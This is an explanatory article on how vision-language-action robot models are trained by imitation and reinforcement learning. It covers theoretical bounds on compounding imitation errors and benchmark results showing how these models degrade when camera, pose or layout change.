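# Imitation and simulated reinforcement learning in vision-language-action models: what each lets a robot do beyond its demonstrations

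## Vision-language-action models and the two ways of training them

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction in ordinary language into robot movements. Engineers usually build one from a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text from the web, and train it further on recordings of robots at work. Google introduced the name in July 2023 with its RT-2 model. According to *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026), people collected RT-2's robot data over 17 months by steering 13 robots by remote control through more than 130,000 runs of everyday tasks in three test kitchens.

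Each of those recordings is a demonstration, a sequence of observations and actions in which a person, or sometimes a planning program, completes a task. The obvious way to use demonstrations is to train the network to reproduce them, which roboticists call behaviour cloning. The alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the network controls a robot, usually a simulated one, and attempts the task many times, while training makes the actions that led to success more likely. Much of the interest in reinforcement learning comes from the hope that it will let a robot go beyond what its demonstrators did.

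### One control step

The network in a VLA is a policy, a rule that maps what the robot observes to what it does next. In Lee's example of one VLA, RT-2, a can of Coca-Cola stands on a counter near some framed photographs. The model receives the camera image and the instruction "move coke can to Taylor Swift", and returns eight numbers, seven of which set the position, rotation and opening of the gripper. The arm moves a few inches, then the model receives a new image with the same instruction and returns eight new numbers. A task like this can take dozens of rounds. A rollout is one whole attempt, from the starting state to success or timeout.

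In a vision-language-action model, a vision encoder turns the images into vectors, a language backbone combines these with the words of the instruction, and an action decoder turns the result into commands (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models*). Newer models often output an action chunk, a short run of consecutive actions, instead of one action at a time. One such model, Physical Intelligence's π0 (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024), takes in two or three camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint angles, and returns 50 actions at once. A robot that accepts 50 commands a second carries out the first 25, and then the model computes a new chunk from new images. The computation takes 73 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card.

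During the half second in between, new camera images cannot change the commands. If a cup starts to slide just after a chunk begins, the arm follows the old plan until the model receives the next images.

### Three kinds of action output

*OpenVLA* (2024) describes an open model with seven billion parameters that many later experiments use as their starting point. Each action consists of seven numbers: three for the change in position, three for the change in rotation and one for the gripper. The designers divided each number's range, from the 1st to the 99th percentile of the training data, into 256 equal bins and replaced the 256 least-used tokens in the language model's vocabulary with the bin numbers. The model predicts these tokens as it would predict text, assigning a probability to every bin. The training loss (cross-entropy) is small when the demonstrated bin received a high probability.

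Suppose the recorded sideways steps, excluding outliers, ranged from −25.6 to +25.6 millimetres. Each bin would then be 0.2 millimetres wide, and a demonstrated step of 10.1 millimetres would fall into bin 178, counting from zero. A step of 40 millimetres would have no bin of its own. The range of the data therefore limits how far the arm can move in one step, and later training keeps this limit unless somebody redefines the bins.

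This scheme is slow because OpenVLA produces its tokens one after another. Kim, Finn and Liang (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, report that a single action takes 0.33 seconds on a data-centre processor. A chunk of eight actions would take eight times as long. They therefore tried direct regression, in which a small added network outputs the action's numbers directly and training minimises their average absolute distance from the demonstrated ones. With this change, and with whole chunks computed in one pass, OpenVLA's average success on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks, rose from 76.5% to 97.1%. Regression accounts for only part of this gain, since they changed several things at once.

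Diffusion and its close relative flow matching start from random noise and refine it into an action chunk. *ScaleVLA* (2026) gives a compact version. In training, one takes a demonstrated chunk $A$, draws noise $\epsilon$ of the same shape, and mixes the two in a proportion $\tau$ between 0 and 1:

$$A^{\tau} = (1-\tau)\,\epsilon + \tau A$$

The network receives the mixture, the image features and the robot's state, and learns to output $A-\epsilon$, the direction from the noise to the demonstration. In use, it starts with pure noise and follows its predicted direction for four steps to produce a chunk, which is 16 actions long on LIBERO. π0 takes ten steps. *CogACT2* (2026) uses chunks of 30 actions and trains its network to predict the clean chunk instead of the direction. *Discrete Diffusion VLA* (2025) mixes the categories by keeping OpenVLA's style of bins but filling in the tokens with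 a diffusion process.

The choice of output matters most where demonstrators disagree. If half of them pass a bottle on the left and half on the right, a regression output must give a single path, and a path through the bottle has the same average absolute error as either path that people took. Token and flow outputs can represent both routes and sample one. Kim and colleagues found regression about as successful as diffusion, which suggests that such sharp disagreements were rare or harmless in their data. Regression also returns the same chunk every time for the same input, so trial-and-error training requires added randomness for the robot to try different actions.

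### What each objective rewards

Write $o_t$ for the observation at time $t$, $l$ for the instruction, $a_t$ for the demonstrated action, $D$ for the set of demonstrations and $\pi_\theta$ for the policy with network weights $\theta$. In slightly condensed form, the two objectives that Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) set out in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* are:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{behaviour cloning:}\quad & \min_\theta \sum_{(o_t,\,a_t,\,l)\,\in\, D} \ell\big(\pi_\theta(o_t, l),\, a_t\big)\\
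\text{reinforcement learning:}\quad & \max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{rollouts of }\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, l)\Big]
\end{aligned}
$$

The loss $\ell$ depends on the output type: cross-entropy for tokens, absolute error for regression, and squared error on the direction for flow. For models that output chunks, *Beyond Imitation* (2026) writes the same loss with whole chunks in place of single actions. $R$ is the reward for being in state $s_t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor at or slightly below one. When $\gamma$ is below one, an early success counts slightly more than a late one.

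Behaviour cloning trains a policy to minimise the total difference between its actions and the recorded ones, without measuring whether the task succeeded. If the task is to put a bowl on a plate, a policy that copies every step almost exactly but closes its gripper just short of the bowl's rim gets a nearly perfect score. Reinforcement learning trains the policy on the outcome, usually through a sparse reward, which is zero except at success or at a few milestones. A clumsy route that works then gets as much reward as an elegant one, apart from any discount for taking longer, and a near miss gets no reward for success.

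The objectives also draw on different observations, which probably matters more for what follows. Behaviour cloning averages over situations that the demonstrators encountered, while reinforcement learning averages over situations that the policy itself brings about, including by mistake. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-VLA* (2026) notes that a policy can give high likelihood to plausible actions and still fail once its own outputs carry it away from "the demonstration support". Small errors then compound because the demonstrations contain no action for the robot's new situation.

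In *LIBERO*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) define the robot's objective as expected success, scored 1 when the goal holds and 0 otherwise. Because learning from such a sparse reward is hard, they instead train the robot to copy demonstrations (behaviour cloning), which they call a surrogate for that objective. A policy that never succeeds receives only zeros, so there is no way to tell from the reward which action to change. A demonstration supplies a target action at every time step.

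### The usual order of training

Most VLAs are trained on both kinds of imitation data before any reinforcement learning starts. *VLAW* (2026) describes the common recipe as training on large-scale data, then supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the target tasks. SFT is behaviour cloning applied to a model that can already act. *VLAW* also reports that some recent projects add a stage in which the policy learns from its own rollouts, often through the algorithms PPO or GRPO.

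Pretraining on robot data is mostly behaviour cloning too, on a much larger and messier collection. OpenVLA's 970,000 demonstrations come from Open X-Embodiment, which pools more than 70 datasets. π0 trained on over 10,000 hours of data, combining open data from 22 robots with its developer's own recordings of 68 tasks on seven robot configurations. In *CogACT2*, AgiBot World alone supplies 946,507 episodes. *Qwen-VLA* also includes first-person recordings of human hands, navigation data and millions of arm movements that a planner computed without simulating physics.

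Fine-tuning sets are tiny by comparison. LIBERO, for example, has 50 demonstrations per task. Black and colleagues offer an intuition for using both kinds of data. The careful demonstrations used for fine-tuning rarely contain mistakes, so they cannot teach a robot to recover from them, while the broad pretraining data include corrections but also a good deal of sloppy work. A policy trained on both should act like the careful demonstrators and also recover when something goes wrong. If this is right, some ability to recover comes from imitation alone, and not every recovery seen after reinforcement learning is due to it.

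The base policy is the policy before reinforcement learning. In *Qwen-VLA* this is the fine-tuned model, which then practises in 128 parallel simulated environments and receives a reward of 1 if the task is complete at the end of an attempt and 0 otherwise. Fine-tuning can use very few demonstrations. Liu, Gao and colleagues gave OpenVLA just 140, because the pretrained model did poorly on their tasks. This warm-up cut the number of simulated steps reinforcement learning needed to converge by about half, though the model eventually reached a comparable level without it.

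### The test suites

Results in this field come largely from a few simulated test suites. LIBERO contains 130 tasks for a single arm, but VLA papers mostly report four sets of ten, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) notes that a standard LIBERO test repeats the instruction, objects, surroundings and success rule of a training task and shifts only the starting positions a little. Its own suite changes the objects, positions, wording, goals and surroundings. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varies the LIBERO tasks along seven dimensions, including camera angle, lighting and the robot's starting pose, which makes 10,030 variants by the count in *RoboSeed* (2026). RoboTwin 2.0 (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has 50 tasks for two-armed robots and uses domain randomisation, which varies clutter, lighting, backgrounds, table height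 and wording at random. ManiSkill is a simulator with its own collection of tasks. Its third version, described in *Demonstrating GPU Parallelized Robot Simulation and Rendering for Generalizable Embodied AI* (Tao, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), runs many scenes at once on a graphics processor and can reach 30,000 frames a second or more, which suits methods that need many attempts.

### What "beyond the demonstrations" can mean

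Demonstration support is the range of situations and actions that the demonstrations cover. The term is ambiguous because a VLA trains on demonstrations at more than one stage. Fine-tuning support covers only the demonstrations used in SFT. Training support covers all the robot data the model has trained on. Sampling support extends the idea more loosely to whatever the base policy can produce with repeated sampling, whether or not anyone demonstrated it.

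A grasp angle that is missing from the 140 warm-up demonstrations may well occur somewhere among OpenVLA's 970,000. A robot that learns this angle during reinforcement learning has left its fine-tuning support but may still be well inside its training support. In the Taylor Swift test, the instruction was outside training support because the robot data contained no Taylor Swift, but the motion of carrying a can across a counter was ordinary. The model used knowledge from the web to identify the destination and a movement it had learned by imitation to carry the can there.

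Sampling support needs a practical limit. A model with token outputs gives every bin at least a sliver of probability, so strictly speaking it can produce any sequence of movements that its bins can express. What counts is how often. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If $p$ is one in a thousand, a thousand attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, but if $p$ is one in a million, the chance is only 0.1%. For practical purposes, a behaviour is inside sampling support if it turns up within a feasible number of attempts, and any claim about whether it is inside support has to state that number.

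There are also four things a robot might gain. A policy's demonstrations might, for instance, show an arm lifting a bowl and setting it on a plate.

*Higher reliability* means the policy succeeds more often at the same task from the same range of starting positions, say in 97 attempts out of 100 instead of 80. A policy can improve in this way just by doing more consistently what the base policy could already do.

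*Recovery from unfamiliar states* means finishing the task from an arrangement of robot, objects or surroundings that the demonstrations do not contain. The robot may reach such a state through its own mistake, or the experimenter may create it, as Liu, Gao and colleagues do by moving the object in the middle of an attempt. The term also covers an unseen bowl or table, as long as the task is still to put a bowl on a plate, although this stretches the meaning of "recovery".

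*A new method for a known task* means reaching the same result in a way that nobody demonstrated, such as pushing the bowl onto the plate without lifting it. Someone has to compare the robot's movements with the demonstrations to detect this, because a success rate only measures how often the robot reaches the result.

*A new task* is one whose instruction and success rule require a result that no demonstration reaches. The boundary is not always sharp. Zhou and colleagues describe a model that could put a bowl on a stove and could turn the stove on, but failed consistently when one instruction combined the two. Its demonstrations covered each part but not the combination. Because the combination has a different success rule from either part, it counts here as a new task, though it is much closer to the demonstrations than a task that requires movements the robot has never made.

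## Why small imitation errors carry a robot outside its demonstrations

A policy can reproduce recorded actions almost perfectly and still fail when it controls the robot. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, gives an example from the racing game Super Tux Kart. A person drives a kart around a track, the computer records each screen image with the steering angle, and linear regression learns to predict the angle from the image. When the learned policy steers, the kart falls off the track three or four times a lap, and no amount of extra driving data fixes the problem. Neither a weak model nor overfitting explains the failure, because the predictions are about as good on new images from the person's driving as on the training images.

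Errors compound over several steps. Sooner or later the policy steers slightly differently from the person, which puts the kart a little off the centre line, and the next image differs from most of the training images. Training made the error small only on average over familiar images, so a larger error is more likely on this one, and it pushes the kart further out. Near the edge, the policy receives images that hardly occur in the recordings. A test on held-out recordings cannot detect this problem, because those recordings also come from the person's driving.

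A robot arm can drift in the same way. If the gripper approaches a mug 5 millimetres to the left of every demonstrated path, it may brush the handle and turn the mug. The camera then shows the mug at an angle from which no demonstrator grasped it.

### A bound on the damage

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved an upper bound on the cost that imitation errors add, and this bound grows with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task has $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of the policy $\pi$, and $\pi^*$ the expert. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the probability that the policy's action at step $t$ differs from the expert's, measured in the states that the expert reaches, and $\epsilon$ the average of $\epsilon_t$ over the $T$ steps.

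One way to derive the bound is to imagine the policy and a consistent expert starting from the same state with the same luck. As long as they choose the same actions, they pass through the same states. Their first disagreement therefore happens in a state that the expert also reaches, so the probability that it happens at step $t$ is at most $\epsilon_t$. Beyond that point $\epsilon$ gives no information, because it describes only the expert's states. The derivation assumes the worst, a cost of 1 at step $t$ and at every later step, which makes $T-t+1$ in all. Adding up the possibilities gives

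$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t\,(T-t+1)\;\le\;T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t\;=\;T^2\epsilon$$

With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, the bound is 10. If errors did not compound and each wrong action affected only one step, the expected cost would be $T\epsilon = 0.1$.

Some tasks come close to the bound. If each of 100 steps carries a 0.1% chance of a slip and the policy never recovers from one, about 9.5% of attempts contain a slip, and the average attempt spends 4.9 steps off course. That is roughly half the bound, because the derivation rounds every $T-t+1$ up to $T$, but still about 50 times as many steps as without compounding.

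The quadratic bound can mislead in robotics, though, because it applies to costs that add up step by step, such as time spent off the track. If the only thing that counts is whether the bowl ends up on the plate, the total extra cost cannot exceed 1, so each $T-t+1$ in the sum becomes 1 and the bound shrinks to $T\epsilon$. In the example, the success rate then falls by at most ten percentage points. The drop can still be large for long tasks. At 500 steps, the same error rate could lower the success rate by 50 points.

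### Asking the expert for corrections

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed to collect the expert's actions in the states that the learner reaches. Their algorithm is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", and in its simplest form it works like this:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
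2. Let the policy control the robot and record the states it reaches.
3. Have the expert label each of these states with the action they would have taken. The robot does not carry out these actions.
4. Add the labelled states to all the earlier data, retrain, and go back to step 2.

To see why this helps, imagine that the policy acts for the first $t$ steps and the expert then takes over. Compare this with a handover one step earlier. The two runs differ in a single action by the policy, after which the expert does their best with the result. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can cost when the expert takes over straight afterwards. Summing over all the handover points gives

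$$J(\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi^*)+u\,T\,\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the error rate in the states the policy itself reaches, which DAgger's training data represent and ordinary demonstrations do not. If an expert can undo any slip within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the bound grows linearly with $T$. If the expert cannot recover from a slip, as when the arm drops a glass and breaks it, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and DAgger's advantage disappears. For a task scored only on success, $u$ is the largest drop in the expert's chance of success that a single wrong action can cause. With $u = 0.05$ and the numbers above, the bound on lost success is 0.005 instead of 0.1.

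A low $\epsilon$ is not guaranteed. The proof requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$ and a strongly convex loss, which deep networks do not meet. Some policy of the chosen type must also be able to match the expert across all the collected states. In the kart game, DAgger needed fewer rounds than the theory suggests. Ross and colleagues used one lap per round, or about 1,000 labelled images, and the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15. Cloning did not improve with more data, because the expert's laps were nearly all alike and contained few recoveries.

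The same problem appeared in Super Mario Bros., where a planning program served as the expert. The cloned Mario often got stuck against obstacles because the planner always jumped from a distance and its recordings did not show what to do right next to one.

The labelling takes human labour. The kart's steering updates five times a second, so 1,000 labels take a person at least 200 seconds, and 15 rounds take at least 50 minutes, for one track and one number per label. For a robot arm, the person would have to supply seven numbers per step while watching an arm that does not respond to their input, and repeat this after every retraining and for every task. A faulty policy would be moving real hardware during the labelling. In a simulator, a planning program can provide the labels instead, if there is a planner that can solve the task. Reinforcement learning also trains the policy in states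 that the policy itself reaches, but it uses a success check instead of a labeller.

### When the length of the task stops mattering

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that plain cloning can do better than the older bound implies, provided that it uses log loss, the cross-entropy that token-output models already use. Let $\hat\pi$ be the cloned policy, $n$ the number of demonstrations, $|\Pi|$ the number of candidate policies and $R$ the largest possible total reward. If the expert always acts the same way in the same state, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the reward lost relative to the expert is at most

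$$\frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

$T$ does not appear in the bound because the proof compares whole attempts instead of single steps. Minimising log loss makes the complete recorded trajectories as probable as possible, which controls the share of attempts that contain any disagreement with the expert. That share is the same whether the expert or the policy is in control, because both pass through the same states up to the first disagreement, so the bound needs no extra term for moving from the expert's states to the policy's. The older result still holds, and anyone who knows only the average per-step error has to allow for growth with $T$. Log-loss training avoids that growth because it controls the share of attempts with any disagreement, which is a stronger quantity than the average per-step error.

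They tested this on a simulated walking figure and the Atari game Beamrider, with attempts of 50 to 500 steps. The gap between the imitator's performance and the expert's was largely independent of the number of steps. The gap did grow with length on a task of closing brackets in the right order, apparently because longer strings require a more complex policy.

Several of the assumptions suit a VLA. It uses the same network at every step, which keeps the set of candidate policies from growing with $T$, and a task scored on success has $R = 1$. The log loss fits token-output models such as OpenVLA, but models trained by regression or flow matching minimise a different loss. Human demonstrators are also inconsistent, and with inconsistent experts the bound on the shortfall shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$, though it still doesn't depend on $T$ when $R$ is fixed.

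The assumption that fits robots least well is that one of the candidate policies matches the expert exactly. Foster and colleagues ensured this in their experiments by giving the expert and the imitator the same type of network. But a person steering a robot arm may see the scene from a different angle than the robot's cameras do, and remembers what happened ten seconds ago, so no policy that works from the current images can copy that person exactly. If even the best available policy disagrees with the expert at some average rate per step, cloning that only counts mismatches can again lose an amount proportional to that rate times $T$. Log loss avoids this only if the mismatch is small by a much stricter measure.

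The bound is also loose at the scale of robot data. With only 1,000 candidate policies, $\delta = 0.05$, $R = 1$ and the 50 demonstrations per task in LIBERO, the formula gives 1.7, which places no limit on a success rate. Lowering it to 0.1 takes about 850 demonstrations, and a network with billions of weights can represent far more than 1,000 policies, even if pretraining narrows the choice. The result gives a reason why cloning need not fail on long tasks, but it does not predict how well any particular robot will perform.

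It also weakens the general case for DAgger. Under the same assumptions, no interactive method can improve on log-loss cloning for every set of candidate policies. Foster and colleagues still expect interaction to help in practice, for more specific reasons. In one example they construct, the expert's first move is very hard to imitate, but a wrong first move is easy to correct. A learner that can ask for corrections therefore needs far fewer demonstrations.

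### Continuous actions

All the bounds so far count exact mismatches between the learner's actions and the expert's, but a robot's movements are continuous. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, point out that this makes the count useless. A learner that sees $n$ points on a smooth curve can estimate the rest to within about $1/n$ and still be exactly right almost nowhere, so its $\epsilon$ is 1. Training can make the distance from the expert's action small, but they prove that small distances can grow exponentially.

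A one-dimensional example of theirs gives the idea. Let $x_t$ be the distance from the demonstrated path and $u_t$ the policy's correction, with

$$x_{t+1}=\xi\rho\,x_t+u_t$$

Take $\rho = 1.1$, and let $\xi$ be either $+1$ or $-1$. The demonstrator never leaves the path, so the recordings do not show which value $\xi$ has. The policy must still use some response $u_t = kx_t$, and no single $k$ keeps the error from growing in both cases. With $k = -1.1$, the error vanishes in one step if $\xi = +1$. If $\xi = -1$, each step multiplies the error by $-2.2$, and 1 millimetre becomes 52 millimetres in five steps. If the policy does nothing ($k = 0$), the error grows by 10% a step in both cases, and 1 millimetre becomes 117 millimetres after 50 steps.

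In that example the error grows even without any action. The main theorem is more surprising because it covers systems in which disturbances die out by themselves, both without any action and under the expert's actions. Simchowitz and colleagues construct a family of such tasks in which the loss in execution over $T$ steps is at least a constant times $1.05^T$ times the best achievable error on the expert's states, up to a ceiling. The factor $1.05^T$ is about 131 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200. The growth comes from the policy's own mistaken corrections. When they simulated such a system, random actions did better than every learned policy, and ordinary cloning got worse in execution as training went on, even while its error on held-out demonstrations fell.

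The theorem's four main conditions are that the policy chooses its action from the current state alone, the action changes smoothly with the state, any randomness is the same in every state, and the learner does not know the system's dynamics. The theorem applies however the learner uses the recordings. It covers even offline reinforcement learning, which has rewards for recorded actions but cannot try new ones, so a reward signal by itself does not solve the problem if the policy never gets to act. For systems that are unstable when nobody acts, the factor can be $2^T$, and no choice of policy avoids it.

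A VLA that regresses one action at a time from the current image would come closest to these conditions. OpenVLA's 256 bins make exact matches possible, but rounding leaves a small error that can also compound. The main theorem does not strictly cover a policy that jumps from bin to bin, because such a policy is not smooth. It also does not cover flow and diffusion models, whose randomness depends on the state, or models that output action chunks, which do not choose each action from the current state. These models are not necessarily safe from compounding errors. Under a weaker theorem that covers many policies with state-dependent randomness, the error in execution can still shrink more slowly with extra data than the error on recordings. Both theorems describe worst cases, though, and nobody has shown that setting a bowl on a plate is one of them.

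Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that long enough action chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially in systems where disturbances fade under a fixed sequence of commands. The policy ignores new images during a chunk, so it cannot respond when a cup starts to slide. But it also cannot react to its own errors and amplify them, and they have time to fade before it chooses its next actions.

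They argue that robot arms often meet the condition, because a fast low-level controller pulls the gripper towards each commanded position. This seems less true of models that output changes in position, as OpenVLA does. If the gripper starts a chunk 5 millimetres too far left, the same changes will leave it 5 millimetres too far left at the end. Controlling the arm's position also won't stand a tipped cup up again.

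For systems that do not settle by themselves, Zhang and colleagues analyse demonstrations in which random disturbances push the expert slightly off course. Each disturbed state is recorded with the action the expert intends there. They prove that adding such demonstrations is enough to avoid exponential growth in error. On a simulated running robot, sufficiently strong noise made cloning about as good as methods that repeatedly go back to the expert. Simchowitz and colleagues prove a related theorem that plain cloning loses at most an amount proportional to $T$ when the demonstrations are sufficiently spread out. Adding noise takes far less labour than DAgger, since the expert performs the task and never has to label a learner's mistakes. But it covers only states near the demonstrated path, so it does not prepare the robot for larger deviations such as a mug on the floor.

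### Errors that the loss treats alike

Since cloning does not measure success, the policy with the lower loss can be the worse one, even where errors do not compound. Suppose two policies each try to fetch a mug in 100 steps. The first is off by 1 millimetre at every step, alternately left and right, so the errors cancel. The second is perfect for 95 steps but misses the mug because it is off by 10 millimetres in the five steps when the gripper closes on the handle. Its average error is still only 0.5 millimetres, half that of the first policy.

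DAgger in its basic form has the same limitation. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, observe that such methods neither need nor benefit from information about what an action costs. They developed a version in which the expert, instead of naming the best action, estimates the cost still to come after a given action, which is roughly how hard it would be to recover from it. This is much harder for a person to provide than a steering angle. Foster and colleagues constructed a task in which such estimates enormously reduced the number of attempts needed by a learner that could interact, but brought no such saving when added to a fixed set of recordings.

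### Causal confusion

A policy can also predict the expert's actions from the wrong evidence. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car whose dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network whose input includes the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on. It predicts the recorded braking very well but fails on the road, because the light stays off until somebody brakes. A network with the dashboard masked out drives better despite having less information, because it has to learn to brake in response to pedestrians.

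They reproduced the effect in the Atari game Pong by printing the previous action in a corner of the screen. The policy given this number had a lower error on held-out demonstrations but scored worse in play. They also cite a driving experiment by other researchers in a near-photorealistic game. A network given the car's past positions as an extra input predicted held-out driving better than one without them, but it covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4). *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) treats this as the most common form of causal confusion and calls it the copycat problem. Successive actions tend to be alike, so a policy that can infer the last one from its inputs can do well in training by repeating it.

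VLAs that receive only the current images are less prone to copying, but they can still rely on other misleading correlations. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot that learns to make coffee while the cup always stands next to a bowl. The policy may locate the cup by looking at the bowl, which works in every training scene. Joint angles, which π0 takes as an input, could mislead a policy in a similar way. It might learn to close the gripper when the arm reaches a certain posture, whether or not the handle is between the fingers.

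As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs. They then find the right subset either by asking an expert about selected states or by running the network with different subsets and comparing the rewards. The second method already uses a small amount of trial and error to choose among imitators.

### What better demonstrations could repair

Some of these failures come from narrow data and would shrink if the demonstrations covered more situations, even with the same cloning loss. Drift is the clearest case. DAgger and noisy demonstrations both keep the cloning loss and change only which states have labels. In the kart game, this stopped the falls, while adding more data of the same kind did not. The failure with the cup beside the bowl is also a data problem, and moving the bowl between demonstrations can fix it.

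The brake light is a harder case because it comes on with the brake in every ordinary recording, so adding more of these recordings doesn't help. Separating the two requires an intervention, such as switching the light on independently of the brake and watching what the driver does.

Other limits come from the training objective. As long as the fit is imperfect, training will remove several millimetres of harmless error even if this adds a millimetre where precision is crucial, and wider coverage does not change how the loss weights these errors. A perfect fit would remove this problem, but the policy would still depend on the demonstrators' methods. If they always lift the bowl onto the plate, pushing it there increases the loss, even if pushing works better. More varied demonstrations could therefore largely fix poor recovery from unfamiliar states, though collecting them takes labour,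 whereas cloning penalises a new method for a known task unless somebody demonstrates it.

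## How imitation-trained models perform when the scene or the instruction changes

We can't tell from theory alone how much narrow demonstrations hurt a VLA's performance, because pretraining may have covered many situations that the fine-tuning demonstrations lack. A more direct test is to take a model trained only by imitation, change one thing about a familiar task and count the successes. After some changes, such as repainting the wall behind the table, the demonstrated movement still works, and the policy only has to produce it from a different image. Moving the bowl requires a different movement, because the demonstrated one would close the gripper where the bowl used to be.

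### Two test suites from 2025

In October 2025, two groups published altered versions of the standard LIBERO tasks, on which leading models were succeeding in over 90% of attempts. For one version, LIBERO-PRO, Zhou and colleagues tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 (Physical Intelligence's successor to π0). When they moved the target object more than 0.2 units, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero. The success rate of π0.5 fell to zero beyond roughly 0.4 units. The gripper kept moving toward the object's position in the demonstrations.

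Zhou and colleagues also ran other trials, including some on a task whose instruction was to put the salad dressing in the basket. When the bottle was removed, the arm still reached for its usual place and grasped at nothing. When alphabet soup was there instead, the arm picked up the soup. When the bottle was back but the instruction read "fdsgfdsgsd", the arm fetched the dressing much as before. The researchers conclude that the models had memorised movements and scene layouts. These trials are only illustrations, but the scores are mostly consistent with them. When the objects were rearranged in the Goal suite, OpenVLA and π0 scored 0%, but π0.5 scored 38%, which is hard to explain by memorised movements alone.

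In LIBERO-Plus, Fei and colleagues varied seven test conditions one at a time. OpenVLA-OFT, Kim and colleagues' faster version of OpenVLA, scored 97.1% on the standard tasks, but 56.4% when the camera was changed and 31.9% when the arm started in a different pose. π0 fell from 94.2% on the standard tasks to 13.8% with the camera change and 6.0% with the different starting pose.

Fei and colleagues call such changes modest, which is debatable. They moved the camera up to twice as far away or swung it around the scene by up to 75 degrees, and shifted the arm's starting joint angles by up to 0.5 (presumably radians, so about 29 degrees). Fine-tuning a policy only on images from one fixed viewpoint does little to teach it how an image from another angle relates to the arm's movements.

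A second camera on the robot's wrist helped a great deal. Without it, OpenVLA-OFT scored only 10.4% under camera changes. The wrist camera moves with the gripper, so its view of an object just before the grasp is much the same wherever the outside camera is. When Fei and colleagues replaced the outside view with black frames, three models completed between 43% and 67% of their attempts, but they completed almost none when both views were black.

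Several models performed well with extra objects on the table but much worse when the target moved. The instruction had surprisingly little effect on what the models did. With a blank instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the Object suite and much worse only on the Long suite. When Fei and colleagues changed the goal within the same scene, for example from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce, success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to carry out the original task.

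Two changes applied together hurt OpenVLA-OFT's performance more than they would have if their effects were independent. Tests that vary one thing at a time therefore probably understate the difficulty of a new kitchen, where the lighting, camera view and layout all differ at once.

### Where the scores stand in 2026

Newer models do much better on LIBERO-Plus, but some of them were trained on the benchmark's own varied demonstrations, so their fine-tuning data already covered the kinds of changes it tests. The table below includes only models fine-tuned on standard LIBERO demonstrations. The scores for π0 and OpenVLA-OFT come from Fei and colleagues. Those for StarVLA-α come from *StarVLA-α* by Ye, Gao and colleagues (2026), who added a simple action output to a vision-language model and used no robot pretraining. In *Spatially Grounded Latent Lookahead for Vision-Language-Action Models*,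 Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) list the score for TBD-VLA and report their own run of π0.5 on the full suite.

| Success on LIBERO-Plus (%) | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | StarVLA-α | TBD-VLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 13.8 | 56.4 | 48.7 | 87.8 | 72.6 |
| Starting pose | 6.0 | 31.9 | 63.4 | 60.4 | 74.6 |
| Wording | 58.8 | 79.5 | 86.8 | 77.4 | 86.0 |
| Lighting | 85.0 | 88.7 | 95.8 | 95.8 | 96.8 |
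| Background | 81.4 | 93.3 | 94.6 | 88.8 | 96.4 |
| Image noise | 79.0 | 75.8 | 75.0 | 89.9 | 87.5 |
| Layout | 68.9 | 74.2 | 80.2 | 84.4 | 86.5 |
| Overall | 53.6 | 69.6 | 77.8 | 83.5 | 84.4 |

π0.5 scores about 97% on the standard tasks, so new lighting and backgrounds cost it almost nothing. Overall it loses about 12 points, compared with 27 for OpenVLA-OFT and 41 for π0. Not all of this is progress since the 2025 tests, because π0.5 came out in April 2025 and Fei and colleagues simply did not include it. Another model with standard LIBERO training, which *RoboSeed* evaluates, drops from 96.75% to 80.03%.

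Most of these models still perform worst when the camera or starting pose changes, though which change is harder varies by model. TBD-VLA handles new cameras best, while π0.5 is best with new starting poses. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 96.2% with changed starting poses for a model that also learns to predict how the scene will develop, although its training data may differ from that of the models in the table. The paper describes changed viewpoints and large rearrangements as unsolved.

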